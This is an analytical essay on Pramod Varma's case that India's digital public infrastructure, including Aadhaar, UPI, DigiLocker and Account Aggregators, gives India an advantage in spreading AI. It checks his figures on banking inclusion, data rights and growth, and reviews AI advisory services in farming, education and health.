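# Pramod Varma's argument for spreading AI through India's digital public infrastructure

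## Varma and the digital systems he helped build

Pramod Varma is an Indian computer scientist and the former chief architect of Aadhaar, the twelve-digit identity number that India links to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and basic details. He also helped design Indian systems for signing documents, storing certificates, making instant payments and sharing financial data. Varma argues that these systems give India an unusual advantage in bringing AI to hundreds of millions of people, and that spreading AI fairly matters more than building the largest model. He bases much of his case on what the systems have already done, especially in banking.

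Varma grew up in a small town in Kerala, in a family of teachers, and spoke no English until his late teens. In 2009 he gave up a career in start-ups to volunteer for Aadhaar, the identity project, he says in *Pramod Varma... on digital architecture and creating hope*, an interview on the podcast Trust Me, I Know What I'm Doing. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, had about 150 staff, 20 of them in technology. It relied on outside partners to enrol people and paid them 40 rupees, about half a dollar, for each number generated. A billion people had a number within six and a half years, Varma said in Microsoft's 2023 podcast episode *EP57 Digital Identity 02*.

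His part in the later systems is less clear. A profile from GERAD, a research centre in Montreal, says he "helped architect" eSign (digital signatures), DigiLocker (stored documents) and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI). Computer History Museum's *Pramod Varma* names him chief architect of all three. GERAD's wording seems safer, at least for UPI. According to *Faster digital payments*, a collection of papers on payment systems, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, launched UPI in 2016, and the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a non-profit company, operates it. Varma was an adviser to NPCI.

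He also became chief technology officer of the EkStep Foundation, a non-profit that builds learning software, and Carnegie Endowment's *Pramod Varma* calls him the "genesis author" of the Beckn protocol. Beckn is a set of common rules for open networks, which are markets that many competing apps can join, so a buyer on one app can deal with a seller on another. It dates from about 2018, when his team turned to India's fragmented markets in trade, farming, jobs and transport, according to a talk by Varma summarised in Computer History Museum's *Digitizing India*.

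Varma is now co-founder and chief architect of Networks for Humanity, which has labs in the United States, Switzerland, Singapore and India. According to AVPN's *Networks for Humanity*, he leads it with two younger colleagues and Nandan Nilekani, the first head of UIDAI. One of its projects is the Finternet, a plan for a common system for holding and trading many kinds of assets.

### What digital public infrastructure means

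Digital public infrastructure (DPI) refers to shared digital systems, such as those for identity, payments and data sharing, on which governments and companies build services. According to The Week's *World Bank hails India's digital success story in G20 key document* (2023), the World Bank defined DPI in a document for India's G20 presidency as "interoperable, open, and inclusive systems supported by technology" that provide essential services.

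Varma contrasts digital public infrastructure (DPI) with ordinary government computing, in which a ministry that wants to digitise farming, for example, will typically write a tender, choose a vendor and commission a complete system. In his Microsoft interview he objects that this assumes the ministry already knows the solution and will still be right about it years later. It also leaves the state to pay for everything. Under DPI, the state provides only the parts that many services need, called "rails", and companies and civil society build the services. In his slides of September 2023, *Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI) Thinking*, Varma writes, "If it can't be reused by others, it's not DPI!" and sorts the rails into five kinds: identifiers, signatures and consent, data sharing, payments, and the finding and delivery of goods.

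### From a new account to a shared bank record

Varma's favourite example of a customer is a woman who sells bananas at the roadside. Suppose she has an Aadhaar number and wants her first bank account. She goes to an approved agent of the bank, perhaps a local shop, gives her number and puts her finger on a scanner. Aadhaar compares the print with the one on file. For a plain identity check it returns only "yes" or "no" (and a person wrongly given a "no" can lose a service she is entitled to). The bank needs more information to open an account, because it must know who its customers are. With e-KYC (electronic "know your customer" checking), her fingerprint also authorises Aadhaar to send the bank her basic details and photograph, so nobody has to copy or inspect paper documents. D'Silva, Filková and colleagues (2019) describe these steps in *The design of digital financial infrastructure*,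 a study for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), and add that India's Supreme Court does not allow banks to insist on Aadhaar for opening an account.

About 1.34 billion people held a live Aadhaar in August 2026, according to the government's Digital India site. Holders made 2.31 billion identity checks in November 2025, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *UIDAI records 231 crore Aadhaar authentication transactions in November* (2025). Free Press Journal's *Aadhaar Authentication Hits Record 231 Crore Transactions In November* reported 471.9 million e-KYC requests in the same month. That is more than 15 million a day, compared with 3 million a day in 2019.

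If the bank needs her signature, she can sign on a phone with eSign after a fingerprint or one-time password confirms her identity. DigiLocker provides other papers that a bank or an employer might ask for. A public body places a digital copy of a certificate directly in her online locker, and whoever receives it can trust it because it came from the issuer. Varma calls the expense of checking such claims by hand the "cost of trust". DigiLocker had more than 700 million users and 9 billion documents by June 2026, according to ministry figures in ANI's *Digital India 2.0* (2026).

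When a customer buys bananas, he scans the printed QR code on her stall with a payment app, enters the amount and approves it. UPI carries the instruction between his bank and hers, and the money moves at once, even if the two use different banks and apps. In the Trust Me, I Know What I'm Doing interview, Varma recalls someone at Stanford asking why such a trader would prefer this to cash. He says she worries less about paying tax than about handling cash, because a husband or a corrupt policeman can take whatever cash she has at the end of the day.

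RBI's *Payment System Indicators* (2026) recorded 803 million of these printed codes in July 2026 and 241.6 billion UPI payments in the financial year to March. IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026) reported 24.72 billion payments in November 2026, worth 31.13 trillion rupees, or about 1,260 rupees each on average. People use UPI mostly for small sums. In the first half of 2026 it carried 86.7% of India's payments by number but 9.6% by value.

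Some months later the banana seller wants a loan, and her bank account holds a record of her earnings. She can share it with the lender through an Account Aggregator, a regulated intermediary that transfers people's financial data between institutions with their consent, without reading or storing it. Once she registers with an aggregator, links her bank account and approves the lender's request, the aggregator fetches the data from her bank. The RBI issued the rules for Account Aggregators in 2016. According to the Department of Financial Services' *Account Aggregator Framework*, registration is voluntary and only firms under a financial regulator may receive the data.

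By September 2026, customers of the Account Aggregator system had linked more than 310 million accounts and completed 500 million consents, according to *Account Aggregator Crosses 500 Million Consents* (2026), a release from Sahamati, the sector's self-regulatory body. The release also counts 2.8 billion accounts as "enabled" for sharing, which only means that the institutions holding them have joined the system. Customers have linked about one in nine of these. Varma's 2023 slides give a figure of 1.1 billion accounts "live" on data sharing, which also counts enabled accounts rather than linked ones.

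### What changed in banking

Varma starts his account of the results in 2009, when he says only 17% of Indians had access to a bank account. In the Trust Me, I Know What I'm Doing interview, he puts the share a decade later at "near 90%". His slides give more cautious figures of "<20%" in 2008 and 80% nine years later.

Varma's starting figure is less certain than he makes it sound. He gives no source for the 17%, and D'Silva and colleagues, whose work his slides cite, put the share of adults with an account in 2008 at 27%. Their figure is also an estimate, because nobody had surveyed the question that year. They took the World Bank's survey figure for 2011 and scaled it back by the growth in commercial bank accounts. The figures are firmer from 2011, when the World Bank's survey found that 35% of adults had an account. That share rose to 53% in 2014 and 80% in 2017, the largest rise in any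 of the 121 countries compared. The gap between men and women shrank from 17 points to 6 over the same six years.

Growth then stalled for a while. The share was still just under 80% in 2021, according to the Atlantic Council, but had reached about 89% in Deloitte figures cited in Business Today's *One in six bank accounts in India remains inactive* (2026). Varma's "near 90%" is therefore right for today, but his claim to Microsoft that India reached "90-plus" in eight years overstates the speed. The Business Today article also reports that about 16% of accounts are inactive. That is four times the norm for comparable economies, but down from nearly half in surveys a decade ago.

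Varma says so many people were outside the banking system because it cost banks too much to sign them up. Checking a new customer's identity used to cost about $25, he says, and with e-KYC it costs 10 cents. If a customer deposits $10 and the bank earns, say, 3% a year by lending that money on, she brings in 30 cents a year. The identity check alone would take 83 years to pay for itself at $25, compared with four months at 10 cents. A bank that turned her away under the old costs was avoiding a loss, not being prejudiced or lazy.

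D'Silva and colleagues report different prices, $15 and 7 cents, from a single estimate of what banks could save. The difference hardly matters, since the cost falls more than two-hundredfold either way. A more serious problem with the example is that the bank pays for the identity check once but pays to run the account every year, and 30 cents may not cover that. Cheaper checks remove the bank's initial reason to refuse the $10 customer, but they don't by themselves make her account profitable.

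### Where the 47 years come from

Varma often says that India did in under a decade what would otherwise have taken about five decades. His slides read, "Per BIS, this would have otherwise taken 47 years". The 47-year figure comes from the paper by D'Silva and colleagues, who call it "one rough estimate" and explain it in a footnote.

They fitted a line relating income per person to the share of adults with a bank account across the 121 countries in the World Bank's 2011 survey. Along that line, account holding rises from 30% to almost 80% as income rises from $5,000 to $20,000. They then projected India's income per person forward from 2008, using the growth forecasts the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had published that April and World Bank population projections. In 2055, 47 years after 2008, India's projected income reaches the level that corresponds to 80% account holding.

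The estimate is a reasonable way to convey scale, and anyone can repeat the calculation from public data, but it is a weak measure of what Aadhaar achieved. It treats differences between countries in one year as a guide to how a single country changes over half a century, and it stretches medium-term growth forecasts across the same period. It also assumes that accounts would get no easier to open at a given income, even as digital technology spread. Most importantly, the imagined India of 2055 has relied on economic growth alone, with neither Aadhaar nor a government campaign to open bank accounts, so the 47 years cannot be credited to Aadhaar by itself. D'Silva and colleagues also acknowledge that the substance of their paper arose from a conversation in Nilekani's office. That doesn't make the arithmetic wrong, but it does mean the estimate originated close to people whose work it makes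 look good.

Later sources state the number with more certainty. IMF's *A digital infrastructure known as the India Stack is revolutionizing access* (2021) cites the same paper for the statement that similar expansions elsewhere "have taken almost half a century", presenting a projection about India as a fact about other countries. The World Bank's G20 document repeated the 47-year figure in 2023. Varma extends the idea beyond banking, saying that India compressed "five to ten decades" of development across several sectors. The BIS estimate does not support this, since it covers only bank accounts.

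The 2055 projection leaves out Jan Dhan, a campaign the government launched in August 2014 to give every household access to a no-frills bank account. By August 2023 it had produced about 501 million accounts, according to Open's *Digital Dividend* (2023). The Atlantic Council attributes two-thirds of India's new accounts to people who opened them to receive government transfers, mainly through Jan Dhan. This somewhat changes the meaning of the $10 example, because many of these customers got accounts so that the state could pay them benefits, whether or not banks saw them as profitable.

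The effects of Aadhaar and Jan Dhan are hard to separate, because the Jan Dhan drive used Aadhaar to identify its customers and would have been slower and more expensive without it. Bureaucrats India's *World Bank's big thumbs up to India's Digital Public Infrastructure* quotes a similar assessment from the World Bank document, which called the role of DPI "undoubtable" and other policies "critical". Account holding had reached 80% by 2017, when UPI was a year old and Account Aggregators were not yet operating, so the credit belongs to identity and e-KYC together with the state's campaign.

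Outside factors also helped UPI grow. Varma told Microsoft that the opening of India's telecom market, which brought phones to a billion people, laid the foundation for everything after it. The price of mobile data then fell from about 270 rupees a gigabyte in 2014 to between 8 and 10 in 2026, according to the ministry's figures reported by ANI. The RBI lists smartphones and growing public trust, along with UPI, among the causes of the boom in digital payments.

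## Why Varma thinks these systems help AI spread

Varma made this argument in a short keynote at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. His subject was diffusion, the spread of a technology into productive everyday use, rather than its invention. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote by Dr. Pramod Varma* (2026), he gave four reasons why India should do well at diffusion. The first is that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, are only part of AI. The second is that other software can call all of India's digital systems directly. The third is that these systems leave records that others can verify, and the fourth is that the law gives people control over those records. He concluded that within ten years, countries with both AI and digital public infrastructure (DPI) will pull far ahead of countries without DPI.

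Nilekani uses the slogan "DPI to the power of AI" to mean that AI can greatly improve systems like Aadhaar and UPI. In his keynote, Varma mostly argues the reverse, that these systems can help AI spread. Nagar and Eaves (2024), in *Interactions Between Artificial Intelligence and Digital Public Infrastructure*, argue that each can help the other, but also list ways the combination can go wrong.

### Using models and building them

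Varma has emphasised using AI over producing it since at least 2024. In AIM's *India's UPI Moment in AI Will Be Driven by Usage, Not Production*, an interview from around mid-2024, he said India's "UPI moment" in generative AI would come "through the usage of AI, more than the production of AI". He was unsure whether India would produce another OpenAI, though he wished Indian model builders well. He also expected large general models to coexist with small specialised ones, such as a model for Indian law that drafts contracts in Indian languages.

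In 2024 Varma was saying that India would gain sooner by applying existing models than by building new ones. By 2026 he was emphasizing that AI is much broader than language models. "LLM is only one part of it," he told the summit, adding that he had done his master's in AI in 1989. The point is true, but a country can accept it and still want an LLM of its own, and Varma did not tell India to stop building one. Nilekani has been blunter. "We are not in the arms race to build the next LLM," he said in remarks that AIM quotes beside Varma's.

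If India mainly uses AI models rather than building them, foreign companies may end up supplying them. Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Indian model company Sarvam AI, thinks this could make India a "digital colony". He argues that foreign companies use Indians' questions to improve their models, then rent those models back to India. In a speech covered by Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026), he compared this to colonial India exporting cotton and importing cloth. Raghavan has a commercial interest in this argument because his company sells models, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

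The government has its own reasons for funding sovereign models, meaning large models built and controlled within the country. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, explained them in NDTV's *No More Borrowed AI, India Needs Independent Models With "Kill Switch"*. He said that existing models do not reflect all the data available in Indian languages, and that India should not be in a position where "somebody else holds the kill switch". The government decided that it needed some capacity of its own, even though many people had advised India to use open-source models and concentrate on applications, which Krishnan called "fairly sound advice".

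That second worry, raised by Raghavan, became more credible in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to advanced AI, according to Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026).

India can also reduce these risks without building a model from scratch, by running "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on computers inside the country. The data can then stay in India, and a foreign supplier cannot easily switch off a copy that India already holds. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan note in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that Sarvam itself now offers this kind of service, including several Chinese models. Running open-weight models does not guarantee good performance in Indian languages or access to the next version.

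The two aims are compatible in principle, since a modest model that works well in Tamil or Marathi helps AI spread, but they compete for money. Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* puts the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, at about $1.2 billion over five years, against $91 billion of capital spending by Google's parent company in 2025 alone. India cannot match that, so Takshashila recommends open-source models and practical uses instead. Yet companies building foundation models, the large general models on which others build, had received about 83% of the programme's committed computing subsidy by October 2026, while researchers, students and fellows had received 0.8%, according to an analysis that Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite. Some imbalance is to be expected, because training a large model takes far more computing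 than most research projects, but the programme does not appear to put use first.

Varma's priority still seems right for most purposes, as long as India can switch models when a supplier raises its price or withdraws. He did not mention this condition in the keynote. It matters most for public services, where an interruption could leave people without benefits or medical care.

### Systems that software can call

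Varma also says that every part of India's DPI has an API (application programming interface), a defined way for one program to request data or an action from another. He calls this "programmability" and credits it for the many apps that companies have built on DPI. APIs matter to his case partly because AI agents, models that carry out tasks by calling other programs, could use them, though Varma did not describe agents himself.

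Suppose the banana seller's daughter applies for a nursing course through a college's AI agent. The college tells her what data it wants and why, and she agrees. The agent then takes three steps.

1. It asks her to prove her identity. She consents to the check and enters a one-time password, and Aadhaar returns "yes" or "no" through an approved organisation.
2. It asks DigiLocker for her school certificate. She approves the release of that document, and ordinary software checks the issuer's digital signature, so the agent does not have to guess whether a scan is genuine.
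3. It prepares a UPI payment for the course fee. She checks the amount and the recipient on her phone and enters her PIN before any money moves.

Language models can invent facts, but here the agent uses the APIs to get her identity, marks and payment status from the systems that hold them. An ordinary web form could take the same three steps, but AI can also help someone who cannot manage the form, perhaps because it is in English.

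Consent gets harder to protect as agents do more. Varma's list of callable services includes UPI "mandates", which let people approve a series of payments in advance. If the daughter approves one for her monthly hostel fee, later payments can go through without her approving each one, including mistaken charges within the limits she set. Someone who trusts the agent may also approve whatever it proposes.

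AI also cannot make up for poor underlying systems. Hans Wijayasuriya told the panel that followed Varma's keynote that AI should not replace clean data, robust APIs and capable institutions, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI in Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI) India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Nagar and Eaves add that advanced AI may not work with the old software many governments still run, and that rebuilding that software can be slow and costly.

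Nagar and Eaves also warn about the cost of inference, which means running a trained model. If each of UPI's nearly 25 billion monthly payments involved a model call costing a tenth of a rupee, the bill would be about 30 billion rupees a year. That is more than twice the 12.75 billion rupees of computing subsidy that the IndiaAI Mission had committed by October. Most payments don't need AI. Nagar and Eaves advise governments to work out which tasks a smaller, cheaper model can do.

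Other countries have APIs too. Nagar and Eaves point to Brazil's Pix for payments and Estonia's X-Road for data exchange. India's advantage, if it has one, comes from having identity, documents, payments and financial data on shared systems that hundreds of millions of people already use.

### Records that others can check

When people and businesses use these systems, they leave what Varma calls a "verifiable data trail" of digitally signed records that others can check. His main example is the invoice a business issues under the goods and services tax (GST), India's national sales tax. He also mentions FASTag, the electronic tag drivers use to pay road tolls, because each toll payment leaves proof that a vehicle made a journey.

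A digital signature is a short code computed from a document's contents and sealed with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which key signed the document and that nobody has altered it since. Varma calls the invoices a "goldmine" and says India is the only country with billions of digitally signed ones. That is doubtful, since Brazil and Mexico also require digital signatures on electronic invoices.

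A signature also doesn't prove that a sale took place, since two companies can issue invoices with valid signatures for goods that never existed. Varma told AIM that the GST system uses AI to detect fraudulent patterns and "circular loops", in which companies bill one another in a ring. A lender can therefore trust where a "verifiable" record came from, but must still judge whether it is true.

AI can use these records for training or to serve one person, and Varma does not distinguish between the two uses in his keynote. In training, a developer pools many people's records and adjusts a model before anyone uses it. To serve one person, a program reads that person's records to answer their request, as when a lender's model examines the banana seller's bank history after she agrees to share it. Verification matters most when serving one person, because the decision depends on that person's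 records being genuine. Training data can contain some errors but needs variety. Invoices contain too little language to teach a chatbot much, though they suit specialised models that predict fraud or late payment.

Nagar and Eaves make a stronger case that DPI can help train AI. They cite fears that language models will run out of human-written data by 2028, and suggest that DPI could supply large, well-organised datasets with people's consent. They say India has already put the data that Aadhaar collects into public datasets for start-ups. This is hard to believe, because Aadhaar discloses so little without the holder's authorisation. They have probably confused Aadhaar records with other government datasets.

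Nagar and Eaves's argument also extends consent beyond what people agreed to. A woman who agrees to an identity check at a bank has not agreed to let a start-up train a model on her details. Nagar and Eaves do insist on informed consent in principle, and warn that DPI data could make AI more biased if marginalised people are missing from it. They recommend checking that the data represents the population before anyone trains AI on it.

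### Who controls the data

Varma told the summit that these records are "controlled and owned by the individuals" because of India's privacy law, the *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (DPDP Act). The act offers people control over some data but does not make them its owners, and most of the act is not yet in force.

Under the Act, consent must be free, specific and informed, and must cover only the data necessary for a stated purpose. Withdrawing consent must be about as easy as giving it. People can ask for a summary of their data and a list of the organisations that have received it, and can have errors corrected and data erased, subject to exceptions. But the Act does not give people a right to take a reusable copy of their data to another company. The banana seller can share her bank history with a lender because of the RBI's Account Aggregator rules, which came seven years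 before the Act.

Varma also said that "data belongs to the small businesses", but the DPDP Act protects only data about identifiable individuals. It may cover a sole trader's records if they identify her. It gives a company no rights over its own invoices, which are Varma's favourite example of a data trail.

People have the least control over their data when the state uses it. If a woman consents to the use of her data for a maternity benefit, the government may also use it to decide whether she qualifies for other prescribed benefits, without asking again. That could save her from applying for each one separately, but the decision is no longer hers. The government can also exempt whole agencies from the Act on grounds such as national security and public order. Economic Laws Practice's *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026) points out that the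 Act sets no time limit on such an exemption and does not require the government to lay it before Parliament. People whose data an exempt agency holds could not complain to the Data Protection Board, which enforces the Act. The government also appoints the Board's members and can remove them.

Two other exemptions directly affect AI. The Act does not apply to data needed for research or statistics if nobody uses it to make a decision about a particular person and the work meets prescribed standards. A developer might argue that training a model counts as research, and the text does not settle this. The government may also excuse start-ups from several duties, including giving notice before seeking consent and telling people what data they hold about them. Varma relies on start-ups to spread AI, so this exemption could weaken people's control over their data in the companies that matter most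 to his argument.

As of December 2026, even the ordinary protections are not yet in force. The definitions and the sections setting up the Board took effect on 13 November 2025. Registration began a year later for consent managers, companies that will let people give and withdraw permissions in one place. The rules on consent, people's rights, the exemptions described above and the penalties start on 13 May 2027, according to Rijo (2026) in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*. Consent managers must apply to the Board, but the government had not finalised any appointments to it by 14 November, an official told Hindustan Times (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026).

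When Varma said in February that the law "is giving us the right to control our own data", nobody could yet use that right. His claim is much stronger in finance, where Account Aggregators already need a customer's consent for each transfer. The claim is also in tension with his enthusiasm for data as an ingredient of AI, because people who control their records can refuse to share them.

### Ten or fifty times better

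From these premises Varma made what he called a "bold prediction" that in ten years, countries that have put AI on top of DPI will have done "10x or 50x better" in economic progress and growth than countries with no such infrastructure. He did not say what he would measure, and the size of the claim depends heavily on that choice. The table shows how fast a country with DPI and AI would have to grow under three readings of the claim, if a country without DPI grows by 2% a year.

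| What "better" could mean | Yearly growth needed for 10x | Yearly growth needed for 50x |
|---|---|---|
| A higher yearly growth rate | 20% | 100% |
| More total growth over the decade | 12% | 28% |
| A larger economy after ten years, from an equal start | 28% | 51% |

Even on its easiest reading, the prediction requires faster growth than China had in its fastest decades, when it grew by about 10% a year. Advanced AI might make such growth possible, but countries without DPI would have AI too, so a tenfold gap between countries with and without DPI is less likely. The prediction makes more sense for the cost of a single service. AI might cut the cost of advice or translation as much as e-KYC cut the cost of identity checks, though even a saving that large on one service would fall far short of a tenfold gain for a whole economy.

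A fair test would also have to rule out other explanations. Poor countries often grow faster than rich ones because they can adopt existing technology. Governments that are good at building digital systems may also be good at building roads and running schools, and a growing economy can more easily pay for all three. Cheap mobile data helped UPI spread and would also help AI spread.

Another problem is that Varma compares countries that have both DPI and AI with countries that have no DPI, so any gap could come from DPI alone. To test whether the two multiply each other, as Nilekani's slogan implies, researchers would also need countries with DPI but little AI. Countries with no DPI may be scarce by then. Rajkotwala and Jadhav (2026) report in *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home* that India has recently signed DPI agreements with at least 24 countries.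 They also note that no Indian statute defines the term, and researchers would need a definition before they could sort countries into groups.

Better evidence could come from comparing similar districts within India that received an AI service at different times. Economists have only begun to organise this kind of work. The research institute NCAER held its first workshop on the economics of AI and DPI in June 2026. The aim, according to NCAER's report on the event (2026), was to identify research programmes that could use data from UPI, GST, FASTag and Aadhaar.

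Varma expects entrepreneurs to spread AI. He said India went from 1,000 start-ups in 2016 to 100,000 today, and he expects a million by 2035. That would take growth of about 29% a year, roughly half the pace he claims for the past decade. But he did not say what he was counting, and India only began officially recognising start-ups in 2016, so a count of recognised firms would start close to zero regardless of DPI's effect. Start-ups give India many chances to find uses for AI that a ministry would never have thought of, which fits Varma's objection to governments that commission a complete system in advance. But he acknowledged that many of them will fail, and the number of companies founded does not measure how many people use their products.

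## His examples in farming, education, health and credit

Varma believes that most Indians will come to AI through voice. At a conference in February 2025, he argued that speaking to digital services would bring 500 million Indians into the "transaction economy", according to a summary by the organiser, Synapse, *How India is betting big on AI to reinvent its economy* (2025). He puts the number of people using UPI at nearly 500 million, and India has roughly a billion adults, so another 500 million would be almost everyone who does not yet pay digitally. Voice would remove their need to read and type, but they would still need a phone and enough money to spend.

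### How a voice service works

Most of the voice services that researchers have described give advice to farmers. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, report on five of them in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. In their example, the rains are late and a Kenyan bean farmer phones to ask when she should plant.

1. A speech recognition model turns her recording into Swahili text.
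2. A translation model puts the text into English, because most good farming guidance exists only in English.
3. Software works out that the answer depends on the weather and requests a forecast from an outside service.
4. A language model reads the forecast, looks up planting advice in a library of farming manuals and writes an answer.
5. A translation model puts the answer into Swahili, and another model reads it aloud.

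She hears the reply five to eight seconds after asking, though many calls take longer. One team's average delay was still just under ten seconds after a 25-fold cut, which means its callers had once waited about four minutes.

An early mistake can make the later steps go wrong too. When a Hindi speaker pronounced "mushroom" as "mushraum", one service mistook it for the Hindi word for mosquitoes and searched its manuals for the wrong thing. Translation models also confused some spellings of *dhaan*, the word for paddy, with a word for money. The language model can also pick the wrong passage or make up a detail, even when working from a reliable manual.

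The five teams built their services between late 2023 and early 2025. Some newer models take in speech and answer in speech directly, so there are fewer steps at which a question can get garbled. Languages such as Bhojpuri, which many people in Bihar speak, remain harder because developers have less recorded speech and text in them.

In AIM's 2024 interview, Varma said that with voice payments "UPI will go through the roof". According to Computer Weekly's *Why voice is becoming India's next payment frontier*, a user might say "Send 500 rupees to Rahul", and the software would interpret the request, check who is speaking and make the payment through UPI. Mistakes matter more when money is involved, so the service needs to read back the name and amount before the user approves, in case it heard "fifty" as "fifteen" or picked the wrong Rahul. A spoken payment also needs a payment system to carry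 it out, whereas the bean farmer got her advice without any of India's digital public infrastructure.

### Farming

In his summit keynote, Varma listed agriculture among India's unsolved problems but did not describe an AI service for it. Slides by his colleague Jagadish Babu, EkStep's chief operating officer, show one in which a farmer asks questions by voice and an AI system answers from AgriStack, the government's digital records of farmers, their land and the crops they have sown. The government had issued 116.4 million AgriStack farmer IDs by 30 November 2026, five months ahead of schedule, according to IANS's *India creates 11.64 crore farmer IDs ahead of target under AgriStack* (2026).

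Jagadish Babu calls this approach "data on rails" and argues that farm AI can only be as good as the records it uses. *From Pilots to Proof* (Sirsikar, Mohan and Pradhan, 2026) reports that his example was MahaVistaar, a service run by the state of Maharashtra. The service began by organising farm data and making existing advice easier to get, leaving for a later phase advice tailored to each farmer's soil and crops. It serves more than 2.5 million farmers, according to Digital Watch's *AI Meets Agriculture*.

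The national government launched its own service, Bharat-VISTAAR, in early 2026. It combines AgriStack records with guidance from the Indian Council of Agricultural Research, according to Agroempresario. Indian Cooperative's *'Bharati AI' Offers One-Call Farm Advice* (2026) reports that farmers can call the service's voice assistant, Bharati, without a smartphone.

There is more research on FarmerChat, an assistant from the non-profit Digital Green. It takes questions by voice, text or photograph and has more than a million users in India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) cites a survey by the research firm 60 Decibels in which 70% of farmers said they had applied its advice within 30 days. The figure probably describes Kenya rather than India, since PAEPARD's *AI-powered advisory tool reaching farmers across Kenya* (2026) announced a discussion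 of a 60 Decibels study of 450 farmers there. Cserep's *AI for agriculture* (2026) gives the same 70% as a share of active monthly users, which would exclude everyone who tried the app and stopped using it.

A larger 60 Decibels survey covered more than 800 users of the five services that Collis and colleagues describe, including FarmerChat. Farmers rated how likely they were to recommend the service on a scale of 0 to 10. The share answering 9 or 10 exceeded the share answering 6 or less by 60 percentage points, compared with 46 for digital farm services worldwide. The sample was unusually well educated, with 30% holding a degree or similar qualification, yet a third found the information hard to understand.

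Surveys like these show that users like the services, but not whether the advice raises harvests, because there is no comparison group and farmers may report following advice they would have followed anyway. Controlled trials are under way. Abate (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, describes one covering 600 Kenyan villages and about 3,000 households. Researchers assign 150 villages each to receive FarmerChat only, a motivational video only, both or neither. They randomise whole villages because neighbours share advice, which would distort a comparison between households. The trial measures farmers' knowledge and practices first, then yields and income, and runs until March 2027. A second trial, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, covers 317 villages and continues through 2027.

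Good evidence from India already shows that digital advice can help farmers, though the service studied may not have used AI. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomised access to a phone-based service among 13,675 rice farmers in Odisha. Yields rose modestly on average. In areas hit by certain kinds of bad weather, harvests rose by up to 9% and severe crop losses fell by up to 21%. An AI service would be worth adopting only if it worked better than this kind of simpler advice, or worked as well and cost less.

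Telugu-speaking farmers in southern India can use a voice agent from the start-up Farm Vaidya. Babu and Ramadugo, in *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*, report that the open-source speech models the company first tried had error rates of 50% or more on real farm conversations, which included dialects, slang and background noise. The company's staff went from village to village and recorded more than 5,000 local words for crops and pests that no dataset contained. They also restricted the agent to official and university guidance, since a wrong pesticide dose can destroy a crop. Field trials then produced more than 5,000 minutes (about 83 hours) of live conversation. That is enough to find faults, but Babu and Ramadugo report no data on yields or incomes. Their account is also not independent, because Ramadugo runs the company and Suresh Babu works at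 the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), which advised it.

FarmerChat works in countries that have neither Aadhaar nor AgriStack, so general farming advice does not depend on India's digital public infrastructure. AgriStack could improve the advice by giving the assistant data on what a farmer grows and where, although the farmer can also provide this information directly.

Digital infrastructure may matter more once the farmer knows what to do. In the survey reported by Collis and colleagues, half of those who had not followed the advice said they couldn't get the supplies or couldn't afford them. A service that also found a seller and a loan would help, and that is roughly the purpose of Varma's Beckn protocol. James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, said the company has piloted an open farm network in Uttar Pradesh whose AI agents help with tasks ranging from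 credit to crop prediction. He was speaking in a session covered by Digital Watch's *AI for Social Good Using Technology to Create Real-World Impact* (2026). Google's charitable arm has also given $10 million to Varma's Networks for Humanity.

Digital Green plans instead to connect FarmerChat to Operator, an OpenAI agent, so that the app can compare fertiliser prices and help with the purchase. If general-purpose agents can use each seller's website, a shared protocol becomes less necessary, though it would still help small sellers who have no website.

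### Education

Varma's main work in education came before the current wave of AI. He played a key role in designing DIKSHA, the government's platform for school lessons, according to his profile at the International Telecommunication Union, which calls it the largest of its kind in the world. Pupils can scan a QR code in a textbook to open a video or exercise on the same topic, and DIKSHA could give them access to an AI tutor in the same way. Varma told the 2025 conference that AI would help deliver education across India, but the organiser's summary doesn't mention a specific tool.

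Sunil Wadhwani, co-founder of the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave a more concrete example at the 2026 summit. A child reads aloud for 20 seconds and a speech model assesses how well she reads. According to Digital Watch's summary, the test costs five paise (a twentieth of a rupee) per child, three million pupils have taken part in a pilot, and there are plans to reach 75 million the following year. At that price, testing 75 million pupils once would cost 3.75 million rupees, though this presumably excludes teachers' time.

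The reading test could run as an ordinary app on a teacher's phone without a shared school platform, though the platform makes it easier to reach every school and collect the results. A speech model may mistake a regional accent for poor reading, which would send a child to lessons she doesn't need.

The summary gives the number of children tested but no learning results. A reading test helps only if the teacher responds to it, for instance by putting children who can't yet read a sentence in a separate group for part of the day. Wadhwani's figures don't show whether teachers do this.

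### Health

Varma is more cautious about health. He said on *Trust Me, I Know What I'm Doing* that India has built the digital infrastructure, but that doctors and patients have been slower to adopt it than banks and their customers were. He said "it might be 2030" before healthcare is upgraded, and he blames the medical profession's conservatism and lack of readiness.

The infrastructure he means is the Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission, a government programme that gives people a health account number to which clinics and laboratories can link their records. A patient who moves to another city can then let a new doctor see her old test results. But a clinic that keeps its notes on paper has nothing to link, and typing them up takes the doctor's time while much of the benefit goes to whoever treats the patient next. Banks had a stronger reason to adopt e-KYC because it saved them money straight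 away. This difference in incentives seems to explain the delay better than conservatism does.

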